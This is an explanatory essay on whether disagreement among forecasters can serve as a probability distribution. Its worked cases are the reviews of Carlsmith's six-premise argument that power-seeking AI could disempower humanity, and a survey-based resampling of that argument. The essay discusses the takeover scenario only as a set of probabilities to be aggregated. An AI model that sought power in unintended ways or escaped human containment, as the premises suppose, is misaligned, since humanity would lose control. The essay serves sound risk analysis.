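# Whether the Spread of Forecasters' Opinions Can Serve as a Probability Distribution

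## The question and the terms it needs

People who argue that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe often break the argument into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. When several people estimate the same steps, their estimates tend to differ widely. Some analysts treat the spread of estimates for each step as a probability distribution over the right answer and carry it through the multiplication, which gives a range of risks instead of a single figure. Whether this is sound depends on what we may infer from disagreement among informed people, an old philosophical question that also matters in practice to forecasters.

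Four people who had read the same report on the subject gave very different probabilities for one step in such an argument. Suppose AI systems have sought power in ways that nobody intended and have done more than a trillion dollars of damage. How likely is it that the trouble then grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power? The philosopher David Thorstad answered 0.5%. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, answered 30%, the philosopher Christian Tarsney 50%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, 95%. A reader without a settled opinion has to decide what these numbers imply about the reader's own uncertainty, and they may not imply anything definite.

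### An argument in six premises

The report was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks. It concerns what may happen by 2070 with what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world, and those models represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining power over people. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

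Each probability after the first is conditional: it applies only on the supposition that every earlier premise has turned out true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Lowest and highest of ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 10% to 90% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 20% to 90% |
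| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 0.1% to 80% |
| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 10% to 95% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 0.5% to 95% |
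| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50% to 98% |

The short labels follow Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad picks this version of the argument as a leading formulation, though he argues that the leading defences of one of the argument's main assumptions fall short. He restates the premises as unconditional claims, but the conditional form matters for the multiplication. The probability that A and B both hold is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and the same rule extends to six steps. Multiplying unconditional probabilities would give the right result only if the premises were independent.

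The product of the six figures is 0.051, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give new numbers for the premises.

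Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and published twelve of the reviews. It asked reviewers to read the report and answer a set of questions, briefly if they liked, and planned to pass their answers to the report's author. These details come from the instructions at the top of one of the twelve, Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). Ten reviewers gave plain percentages for the premises, though one of them left the last premise blank, and the table's final column comes from those ten. Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, combined several premises into one and put the total above 77%. An anonymous computer scientist gave mostly bounds, with a total under 0.001%. Thorstad's total was 0.00002%.

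Reviewers could also agree on the overall probability while disagreeing about nearly all the premises behind it. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave an overall probability of 2%. Wallace thought it 10% likely that building APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and, given the earlier premises, 95% likely that some of them would seek power and do great damage. The engineer's figures for the same two premises were 90% and 10%.

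### Credences, parameters and models

A *credence* is the probability that a person assigns to a proposition, given what that person knows at the time. Carlsmith's credence could therefore double in a year while the proposition stayed the same. A *premise* is one step of an argument that somebody has split into steps, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

A *parameter* is a quantity in a model that the modeller takes to have a true value, which may be unknown. The share of faulty bolts in a crate is an example. An inspector who has tested twenty bolts does not know the share, but can describe that uncertainty with a distribution that makes some shares more likely than others, and can narrow the distribution by testing more bolts. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for an essay prize, treats the probabilities of the six premises as parameters in this sense, though people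 dispute whether such probabilities have true values as the share of faulty bolts does.

The *spread* is the variation among different people's estimates of the same thing. For the disempowerment premise, the ten reviewers' estimates range from 0.5% to 95%.

*First-order uncertainty* is uncertainty about the premise itself, as expressed inside a given model. A 40% credence in disempowerment already includes it, because someone with that credence does not know whether humanity would keep or regain control, but thinks it somewhat more likely than not.

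*Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the model is right, including its list of premises and the way they combine. It can remain even when someone knows exactly how likely each premise is. Carlsmith acknowledged that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false, for instance if people built APS systems out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive to do so. He therefore regarded the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound and considered adding a percentage point or two. In his review, Kokotajlo gave six figures that multiply to 44% but put the overall probability at 65%, and he raised a general worry about arguments that multiply many stages.

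### Two ways to average probabilities

The *linear pool* is a rule for combining several people's probabilities into one by taking their plain or weighted average. If each person instead gives a whole distribution, drawn as a curve over possible values, the linear pool is the average of the curves.

The *geometric mean of odds* combines people's probabilities by first converting them to odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. With *n* people, the rule multiplies their odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the resulting odds *o* back into a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*). Some writers call this averaging log odds because it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

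If one person gives a probability of 1% and another gives 49%, the linear pool with equal weights is (1% + 49%)/2 = 25%. The other rule takes the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1/99, or about 0.0101, and 49/51, or about 0.961. The product of the odds is 0.0097, and its square root is 0.0985. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.0985/1.0985, or about 9%.

The gap between 25% and 9% is large enough to reverse a decision. A bet might pay $5 if the event happens and cost $1 if it doesn't. The expected result is a gain of 50 cents at 25% and a loss of 46 cents at 9%.

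Most of the difference comes from how the rules respond to very small probabilities. If the person at 1% moves to 0.01%, the linear pool falls only from 25% to 24.5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 9% to about 1%, because that person's odds have shrunk by a factor of about a hundred. The geometric mean of odds is equally sensitive at the other end, where the odds at 99% and 99.99% also differ by a factor of about a hundred.

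In the reviews of the six-premise argument, the two rules hardly differ on the disempowerment premise, where the ten answers average 55% by the linear pool and 52% by the geometric mean of odds. They differ much more on the reviewers' overall totals, which average about 12% by the linear pool and about 1.5% by the geometric mean of odds. A good part of that gap is due to one reviewer, Thorstad, whose total is 0.00002%. Without that total, the linear pool rises only to 14%, while the geometric mean of odds more than triples, to 5%.

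The geometric mean of odds is popular among forecasters, but it has opponents. *Average probabilities, not log odds* favors averaging the probabilities instead. It considers a reader who knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which of two experts to trust, when one gives a proposition a probability of 1% and the other 10%. The linear pool gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. With either method, the reader gets a single number and can't work out from it how far apart the experts were.

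### What "uncertainty" refers to

The remark that there is great uncertainty about disempowerment can mean that people's credences differ widely, that is, that their spread is large. It can also mean that each person is very unsure, which for a yes-or-no question means that their credence is close to 50%. Or it can be advice that the reader should be very unsure. How unsure the reader should be depends on everything they know, and other people's credences are only part of that.

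All three can differ in a single case. Ada and Bruno are each 95% sure that the 9.15 train leaves from platform 4. The spread between them is zero, and each is only slightly unsure. Carla knows that they both looked at the same printed timetable, that it is last year's, and that the station has since moved half of the platform 4 trains to other platforms. Carla should be roughly 50% sure, which is as unsure as anyone can be about a yes-or-no question.

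Suppose instead that Ada says 5% and Bruno says 95%, and Carla knows that Ada was guessing while Bruno had just looked at the departure board. The spread is now very wide, although neither Ada nor Bruno is less sure than before. Carla should be about as sure as Bruno.

The published reviews contain the same mixture. Thorstad put the probability of disempowerment at 0.5% and Kokotajlo put it at 95%, so each was nearly sure, in opposite directions, while Tarsney, at 50%, was as unsure as possible. If every reviewer had answered 50%, there would have been no spread, but all of them would have been as unsure as Tarsney. A single credence also doesn't show how firmly its holder stands by it. We know Carlsmith could easily have written something other than 5% only because he said his estimate wandered between 1% and 10%.

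The dispute is over how the spread should affect the reader's own uncertainty. Analysts who treat the spread as a probability distribution, as the survey-based *'Dissolving' AI Risk* does, take people's answers as evidence of what a premise's true probability might be, and carry the whole range through the argument. Conciliationists hold that disagreement with an epistemic peer is a reason to move one's credence towards the peer's. An epistemic peer is someone as well informed and as likely to be right on the question as oneself. Defenders of steadfast views hold that a person who has weighed the evidence well may keep their credence even after learning that a peer disagrees. Others trace the spread to differences in people's information and starting assumptions, and think the reader should examine those differences before concluding anything from the width of the spread.

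## The case for treating the spread as a distribution

The idea of treating people's disagreement as a probability distribution came to AI risk from the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each should have produced many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of one. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that this puzzle comes mostly from how people had done the arithmetic.

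### Resampling the Drake equation

The arithmetic is usually some version of the Drake equation, which estimates *N*, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect, as a product of seven factors:

*N* = (stars formed per year) × (fraction of stars with planets) × (habitable planets per star with planets) × (fraction of those planets where life begins) × (fraction of living planets where intelligence develops) × (fraction of intelligent civilisations that we could detect) × (years for which a civilisation stays detectable)

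Astronomers know the first two factors of the Drake equation fairly well, but the fraction of habitable planets where life begins is uncertain by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most people who use the equation still enter a single best guess for each factor and multiply the guesses together.

Sandberg and colleagues use a made-up example to show how single best guesses can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best single guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should expect 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, multiply, and repeat this many times, the galaxy has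 no intelligent life about 21% of the time. The average number of stars with intelligent life is still 100 because a minority of draws give hundreds or thousands, but half of all draws give fewer than about nine.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with real estimates, using dozens of published Drake equation calculations whose totals range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations. They broke these calculations into factors, picked one published value for each factor at random, and multiplied the values together. A total that combines different people's answers in this way is called a *synthetic estimate*. They repeated the process many times to get a distribution of totals, which they described as a picture of the research community's collective uncertainty.

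Of the original published totals, 64% were above 100, and anyone who took such a figure at face value would be very surprised to find the galaxy empty. The synthetic estimates had a median of 100, but their low tail stretched over more than 30 orders of magnitude. *N* was below 1 in 30% of them, which Sandberg and colleagues read as a 30% credence that we are alone in the galaxy. (*N* is an expected number, so a value just below 1 does not strictly mean that the galaxy is empty, but they found that the approximation made very little difference.) *N* was below one in ten billion in 10% of the synthetic estimates, low enough for us to be alone in the observable universe.

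A few unusual papers could produce a result like this. To check, Sandberg and colleagues used a bootstrap, a standard technique that resamples the data many times and records how much the answer changes. The 30% figure ranged from 27% to 52%, so it doesn't depend on one or two outliers. The 10% figure ranged from 0.2% to 20%, so it is much less reliable.

In their second method, Sandberg and colleagues replaced the published guesses for each factor with a distribution chosen to represent what science can currently support. For the time a civilisation stays detectable, for example, they used a range from 100 years to 10 billion years, with equal weight on each order of magnitude. The widest distribution by far is for the number of times life begins per habitable planet, which has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The amount of suitable chemical material on a planet could vary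 by 20 orders of magnitude or more, depending on whether life needs thin films or unusual concentrations of particular molecules. The rate at which this material turns into living things is even less certain, because it may fall exponentially with the size of the molecules that have to form by chance. They centred the distribution on life beginning once per planet, a high rate that they chose because it made their own case harder to make.

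| | Resampled published estimates | Distributions from scientific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean *N* | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median *N* | 100 | 0.32 |
| Credence that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Credence that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

The origin of life accounts for most of the result in the second column. With every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, with no uncertainty, the two credences fell only to 41% and 32%.

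The gap between the columns matters to anyone who wants to borrow the first method. Sandberg and colleagues offered the spread of published estimates as a proxy for uncertainty, though they thought overconfidence had made it too narrow. This did not weaken their argument that an empty galaxy was plausible, because wider distributions make one more plausible. Resampling the literature already gave a 30% chance of an empty galaxy, and the true state of knowledge would presumably give a higher one. An analyst who applies the method to another subject has to check again which way an error in the width would push the answer.

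### Forty-two people and six premises

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* applied the first method to Carlsmith's argument in 2022. Its author, a health economist, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund with an interest in AI. The Future Fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans substantially.

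The existing reviews of Carlsmith's report did not quite fit the contest question. Unlike Carlsmith, the Future Fund assumed that somebody builds AGI, and it asked about systems out of human control, not systems that people deliberately misuse. The essayist therefore wrote a new survey for readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a blog and two discussion sites where AI risk is often discussed. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as experts, some only marginally.

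| Premise, given AGI and the premises above it | Average, all respondents | Average, self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
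| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Average when asked directly for the overall risk** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

These averages are geometric means of odds. The essayist was reassured that the last two rows are close, which suggests that people who gave probabilities for the steps had roughly the same overall risk in mind. The self-described experts arrive at a higher risk almost entirely because of the fifth premise. They gave a misbehaving AGI a three-in-four chance of escaping human control, while respondents as a whole put the chance slightly above even.

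The essayist first changed every 0% answer to 1% and every 100% answer to 99%. An answer of 100% corresponds to infinite odds, which can't be averaged meaningfully with the other answers, and the essayist assumed that people who wrote 0% or 100% meant "almost certainly". As a result, somebody who answered 99.9% counted as more confident than somebody who answered 100%. Changing 0% to 1% also made the result less extreme, because any synthetic estimate that drew a 0% would otherwise have been zero.

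A spreadsheet then generated 5,000 synthetic estimates, each made by drawing one person's answer at random for each of the six premises and multiplying the six answers together. About half of the estimates were below 3%, about 7.6% were above 35%, and about 5% were at or above 50%. The essayist concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but added that a pessimist could reply that if we find out we don't, the risk is probably much higher than we had supposed.

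### Why high draws do not cancel low ones

Random draws don't necessarily even out, even if people's answers scatter more or less symmetrically around 60%. A draw of 50% on one premise can be offset by a draw of 70% on another, since 50% × 70% is close to 60% × 60%. But although six draws of 60% multiply to about 5%, most synthetic estimates need not land near there.

This works for small deviations but fails for large ones. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, well below 5%, and the product stays at 1.3% even if the draw for the sixth premise is 100%. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, a draw can raise the product by at most a factor of 1.67 compared with a draw of 60%. A draw of 10% lowers it by a factor of 6, which takes four draws of 100% to offset. A draw of 1% lowers it by a factor of 60.

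With six premises, each synthetic estimate has six chances to include a low number. If one in ten answers to each premise is below 10%, then 47% of synthetic estimates will include at least one such answer. The essayist compares the argument to a knockout tournament, which even the best team often fails to win because a single defeat eliminates it, whereas in a league it can recover from a loss.

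The resulting distribution has many very low values and a few high ones, so a single number can't describe it well. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 synthetic estimates is 9.65%. Their geometric mean of odds, which is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, is 1.6%, and the essayist used this as the headline figure. Only the geometric mean is below the Future Fund's 3% threshold, so only it would have been grounds for a major change of plan. People disagree about which of the two, if either, gives fair odds for a bet, and the answer depends on whether a premise's probability can have an unknown true value.

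Part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which the essayist presented as the effect of taking uncertainty into account, comes from averaging the answers to each premise in a different way. When draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of their products equals the product of their arithmetic means, however wide the distributions are. The essayist later multiplied the plain averages of the six sets of answers and got 9.74%, practically the same as the synthetic estimates' mean of 9.65%. (Some respondents had skipped questions, which probably accounts for most of the difference.) The fall from 18.7% to 9.65% could therefore have been found without a simulation, but the simulation also shows the shape of the distribution around that mean.

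Several further checks suggest that the shape isn't an artifact of the spreadsheet. In one, the essayist made 20 versions of Carlsmith's own six probabilities, shifting each probability by at most 1%. The synthetic estimates stayed close to Carlsmith's original total, as expected when the inputs barely vary. With the self-described experts alone, or with an adjusted version of the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of synthetic estimates fell below 3%, compared with about half in the main run. Merging the six premises into four produced fewer very low totals, because six low draws in a row were no longer possible, but left the geometric mean of odds largely unchanged.

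The results held up less well when the essayist, at a reader's suggestion, dropped the lowest and highest 10% of answers to each premise and reran the simulation. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Low-risk results were still common, but most of the extremely low ones were gone. After the trimming, only the premise about humanity losing power still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more, and the essayist accepted that the essay had missed this important limitation.

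So a minority of respondents accounted for most of the gap between 7% and 1.6%. They may have had excellent reasons for their answers, or they may have answered in a hurry or found it hard to put numbers on such things. The method gives their answers the same chance of selection in either case. A respondent with extreme answers to three premises can also distort far more synthetic estimates than their share of the survey would suggest, because each answer is drawn separately.

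The essayist thought the weakest part of the argument was its implicit premise that surveying people interested in AI risk yields a reliable distribution of the risk's probability. If the people who read those sites are too alarmed or too complacent as a group, the results will be biased in the same direction. The essayist argued that the mechanism would still hold with better data, because multiplying the answers would skew the total downwards whoever supplied them, as long as some of the answers differed by a factor of ten or more.

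That defence seems right about the arithmetic, but it gives no reason to treat the spread of people's answers as a measure of uncertainty.

### What a single number claims

The most general argument for using distributions is that a single number overstates what we know. Sandberg and colleagues argue that entering one value in the Drake equation for the fraction of planets where life begins, and then treating the product as meaningful, amounts to claiming complete certainty about that fraction. People who use the equation admit in the surrounding text that the factors are guesses, but this admission doesn't affect the result. To make the result reflect our uncertainty, we have to enter the factors as distributions.

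This argument is hard to dispute for the Drake equation. Some fraction of the galaxy's habitable planets has life, and a person who writes down 0.1 when it could as easily be 10<sup>-30</sup> has misstated what they know. The argument applies only when the parameter has a true value and the analyst cares about something other than the mean. In the made-up case of the nine factors, using single guesses gave exactly the right expected number of civilisations but the wrong chance of there being none.

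Even where both conditions hold, the argument shows only that the analyst should use some distribution, not that it should be the one built from other people's guesses. Sandberg and colleagues built a separate distribution from chemistry and astronomy, and the two methods' results for the observable universe differed by a factor of almost four.

A more practical version of the argument is that knowing the distribution can change what someone should do next. The essayist asked readers to imagine a house that, as far as its new owner knows, has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The owner buys expensive insurance. Then a builder explains that an electrician called Smith wired some of the houses in the area so badly that they have a 50% chance of fire each year, while the rest have about a 1% chance. The overall risk may still be 10%, but finding out who did the wiring is now a better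 option than insurance. If it was Smith, the owner should rewire or sell. Otherwise, the owner can stop worrying.

The recommendations in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* follow this pattern. If the risk from AGI is very high, it might be worth giving up a large part of its economic benefits to avoid disaster. If the risk is very low, governments could treat AGI much as they treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a big response when something goes wrong. A policy designed for a middling risk could be wrong in both cases, so the essay recommends that funders spend more on finding out which case we are in.

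The essayist also used the simulation to identify where more research would help, by comparing the draws behind synthetic estimates below 3% with those behind estimates above 35%. The answers about incentives to build AGI looked much the same in both groups, so learning more about incentives would do little to tell the groups apart. The answers about whether humanity would lose power looked quite different, so the essayist recommended more research on whether people could contain an AGI that was trying to take over.

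The comparison with the house holds only if there is a fact like Smith's wiring, already settled, that someone could check. Two respondents who answer 5% and 90% about containment might differ because of such a fact, in which case research could show which of them is closer to the truth. Or they might agree about everything anyone could check today but weigh it differently.

### The practice in health economics

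The essayist regarded this approach as ordinary. Health economists, who estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost, routinely give distributions to the parameters in their models. A model of a cancer drug might include the chance of relapse, the cost of a week in hospital and the quality of life of patients in remission. The analyst draws a random value for each parameter many thousands of times, rather than fixing it at its best estimate, and reports how often the drug is good value. It looks careless by that standard to only multiply six best guesses about AI.

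A drug's effect can remain quite uncertain even after a trial. The essayist mentioned cancer drugs that are estimated to be 50% better than anything else on the market, but whose 95% confidence intervals include no improvement. The essayist thought it would be surprising if we knew nearly every premise about AI risk more precisely than we know the effect of a drug that researchers have tested on patients.

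This is a good reason to expect wide distributions for AI risk, but a weaker reason to take them from a survey, because health economists usually get theirs from patient data. Suppose that 30 out of 100 patients in a trial relapse. The best estimate of the relapse rate is 30%, and by ordinary sampling theory the true rate for similar patients probably lies between 21% and 39%. If 300 out of 1,000 patients had relapsed, the range would be about 27% to 33%. As with the inspector's bolts, the width depends on the number of observations.

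The 42 answers about AGI have no such connection with their subject. A survey of 4,200 people would have measured the spread of opinion more accurately, but it would have added no observations of AGI, and there is no reason to expect a narrower spread. The width depends on who took part and how much their answers differed. It could be too small, as Sandberg and colleagues thought it was in the Drake literature, if everybody had read the same few reports, or too large if some respondents had misunderstood the questions. The essayist noticed, for example, that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, and such differences become part of the distribution.

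The survey also didn't ask people how unsure they were. It took one number from each person for each premise, because the essayist planned to generate the distributions by resampling. Some respondents complained that one number couldn't express what they thought. Several had what the essayist calls bimodal views, with most of their weight on a low value and a high value. Somebody who thinks that containment will be either nearly hopeless or quite easy might answer 50%, and the simulation would treat them as if they thought 50% was the right value.

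### A forecaster drawn at random

An outsider who can't study the question might have a different reason for using the spread. For example, a finance minister might have thirty forecasts of next year's growth and no way to tell which forecaster will be right. The minister could pick one at random and rely on it, but part of the uncertainty would then come from the random choice, and that part would be larger the more the forecasters disagreed.

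Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, defend this reading for economic forecasts. Economists often combine forecasts by taking their average, and they often judge the average by its own past errors. Lahiri and colleagues think that a policy maker should instead attach to it the uncertainty of a typical forecaster, drawn at random from the group. They use an identity that holds for any set of numerical forecasts once the outcome is in:

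average squared error of the forecasters = squared error of their average forecast + average squared distance of the forecasts from that average

The last term is disagreement. Suppose four people forecast growth of 1%, 2%, 3% and 6%, and growth turns out to be 1%. Their errors are 0, 1, 2 and 5 points, so the average squared error is 7.5. Their average forecast of 3% missed by 2 points, so its squared error is 4. The forecasts lay 2, 1, 0 and 3 points from that average, and the disagreement term is the average of those distances squared, which is 3.5. Adding 4 and 3.5 gives the average squared error of 7.5.

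Measuring uncertainty only by the errors of the average forecast leaves out the 3.5. Lahiri and colleagues give two other reasons to include it. First, statisticians who average over several models count the differences between the models' predictions as part of their total uncertainty. Second, central banks publish fan charts, which show a forecast as bands of decreasing likelihood, and the public will eventually stop believing the bands if outcomes keep falling outside them.

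The identity can also support the opposing case. Since the disagreement term is never negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the forecasters' average squared error. A minister who can rely on the average has no need to pick a forecaster at random, and might reasonably ask why the greater uncertainty of a random pick should apply to the average. Lahiri and colleagues largely answer that the policy maker's position calls for the broader measure. This answer is more persuasive for somebody who has to back one forecaster's whole view of the economy than for somebody who only needs a number.

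Even on their account, disagreement makes up only part of the total. They model each forecaster's error as the sum of a personal bias, a personal error that varies from one forecast to the next, and a shock that affects everyone equally, such as an unforeseen recession. This shock produces *shared error*, which moves every forecast away from the truth by the same amount and so does not affect the spread. If the four forecasters above had all said 3%, the disagreement term would have been zero, but each would still have missed by 2 points.

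To make their calculation work, Lahiri and colleagues assume that personal biases fade as forecasters gain experience, that one forecaster's personal errors are independent of another's, and that both are independent of the common shocks. One can at least check these assumptions against a record. For professional forecasters, they had forecasts and official figures for 108 quarters of American growth and inflation, from 1991 to 2017, so they could estimate the shared part of the error and add it to the disagreement. They note that economists still debate whether disagreement alone can stand in for uncertainty.

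There is no record for AI catastrophe, so an outsider can calculate only the disagreement term. Treating that term as the whole distribution requires assuming that the shared error is small. It also requires having no reason to think one forecaster better informed than another, as the argument supposes. A reader who has gone through several of the published reviews probably has such a reason.

If the reader is that ignorant, the argument leads to about 12%, the linear pool of Carlsmith's reviewers, and not to 1.6%. The linear pool is the overall probability a reader has for a yes-or-no event before picking a forecaster at random and adopting that person's probability. The reader also takes over one forecaster's whole argument, whereas a synthetic estimate may combine Thorstad's answer to one premise with Kokotajlo's answer to the next.

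## Conciliationists on disagreement as a reason to revise one's credence

Most people who argue about AI risk already have an opinion of their own, unlike an outsider who picks a forecaster at random. Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement from that position, where someone has thought a question through and reached a credence, then learns that an equally capable person has reached a different one. Conciliationists think that both should usually revise their credences, often by a lot.

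### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007) gives a widely used example in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and the other becomes highly confident that it is $45. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right about as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired tonight, has drunk more than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen concludes that both should now give the two amounts roughly equal credence.

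The first diner can argue that the sum comes to $43, so his friend must have made a mistake, but she can make the same argument about him. If two watches of the same make and age show 4:10 and 4:20, neither owner should trust their own watch more just because they are wearing it. The diner could also use his argument against 17 expert mental calculators who had all reached $45, and Christensen thinks it would be grossly irrational to stay fully confident in $43 against all of them, even if $43 were correct.

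Christensen therefore limits what a person may use in judging who made the mistake. Under this *independence requirement*, the diner may consider his friend's record, how much wine she has had and how hard she seemed to concentrate, but not his own reasoning about the bill. If the remaining considerations make his own error as good an explanation of the disagreement as hers, he should move towards her answer.

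The requirement doesn't force people to take every answer seriously. If the friend had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, the diner could keep his answer. Christensen thinks he has a better reason for this than trust in his own arithmetic. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. The diner could know that the check is more reliable without having any view about tonight's bill.

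The independence requirement rests on a more general point about evidence of one's own mistakes. Suppose a doctor works out a dose, then learns that someone had given her a drug that makes 99% of people err at such tasks. She should have a colleague check the dose even if she is one of the 1% whom the drug doesn't affect, because she can't tell that she is. Christensen (2011) later defended the requirement at greater length in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, arguing that some of its difficulties also arise for views that call for less revision.

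### The equal weight view

Under the *equal weight view* in Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), a person who learns that an advisor disagrees should assign the same probability to being right as they would have assigned beforehand to being right in a disagreement of that kind. "Beforehand" means setting aside the person's detailed reasoning on the question and whatever they know of the advisor's reasoning; it need not mean earlier in time. The kind of disagreement can include its circumstances, such as hot weather in which the advisor can't think straight.

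Elga counts an advisor as a person's peer if, supposing they disagree, the two are equally likely to be mistaken. This is looser than the usual definition because it doesn't require them to be equally intelligent or well informed.

The main argument for the view concerns two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging horse races. They watch a race and disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right. After a hundred such disagreements, that person could conclude that they had been right about 70 times and their friend about 30 times, and that they were therefore the better judge, without looking up a single result. Elga finds this absurd, and it does seem so. Any figure above 50% would have the same consequence, though figures closer to 50% would require more disagreements.

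In those cases, each person just has an answer, but Christensen also describes two meteorologists with the same data, training and record, whose credences in rain are 55% and 45%. Both should revise, and another example suggests how far. A doctor has a credence of 65% in diagnosis A and 35% in diagnosis B, and a colleague has the reverse. Christensen argues that if the doctor knows the colleague is even slightly more reliable, the doctor should treat the patient for B, which requires moving more than halfway toward the colleague's credences. If the colleague is exactly as reliable, moving about halfway seems right.

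Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, reaches a similar result for people who simply believe or disbelieve something. Two people with equally good eyesight look at the same lawn. One seems to see the dean standing there, and the other sees nobody. Feldman thinks both should suspend judgement once they have told each other what they see. Neither can inspect the other's experience, but each knows that the other has had one, and evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim.

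### A new credence or a distribution

Conciliationists say which credence people should move to. The meteorologists should both end up at about 50% for rain, but it doesn't follow that 45% and 55% are two possible values of a hidden quantity, each with its own probability. Similarly, a conciliationist who revises their credence in disempowerment after reading the reviews of Carlsmith's report still has a single credence.

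The restaurant case differs from the forecasting case because the diners were estimating an amount of money, which they could check with a calculator. A diner who gives $43 and $45 equal credence has a probability distribution over the size of the share, built from two people's answers. The meteorologists were giving credences in rain. Whether or not it rains tomorrow, the outcome will not show that 45% or 55% was the true value.

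A conciliationist could still treat the spread as a probability distribution over which peer is right, provided that there is a fact about which credence is right. Christensen's paper suggests that the right credence could be the one the evidence supports. For most of the paper, Christensen assumes that any body of evidence supports exactly one fully rational response, though some philosophers think that peers may rationally differ. On this assumption, one of the meteorologists may have responded correctly to the data, and each could be 50% confident that it was the one who said 55%. That distribution is coherent, but it describes what the data support, not the weather. It also doesn't affect whether they should take an umbrella, since half of 55% plus half of 45% is 50%.

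The record would also need different weights from those resampling gives. Suppose four diners do the sum, and three get $45 while one gets $43. Each diner is right 90% of the time and gets any particular wrong figure 2% of the time, independently of the others. If one of these two amounts is correct and they were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of $45 are (0.9/0.02)<sup>2</sup>, or about 2,000 to one. Drawing one of the four answers at random would give $43 a probability of 25%. Elga likewise accepts that numbers matter, and holds that someone whose 99 peers in arithmetic all agree on a different answer should become extremely confident in theirs. If the three diners had copied from one another, however, their agreement would be little more evidence than a single answer.

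When two diners give different amounts, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be, so some of the probability should go to amounts that neither gave. Resampling gives no weight to an answer that nobody has offered.

When there are several premises, a record of which peer is right also has to allow that someone who is right about one may be more likely to be right about the next. If so, the record should keep each person's answers together, which synthetic estimates don't do.

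### The trouble with averaging

It is natural to read the equal weight view as a linear pool, because the point halfway between two credences is their average. Elga warns that the view doesn't in general call for simple averaging, since people may trust the same advisor more about arithmetic than about euthanasia. In *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) looked for a precise rule and found that straightforward averaging conflicts with basic principles of probability.

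The most important of these is Bayes' rule for learning from evidence. Someone who learns that A is true should change their credence in B to their earlier credence in B given A. This equals their earlier credence in A and B together divided by their earlier credence in A.

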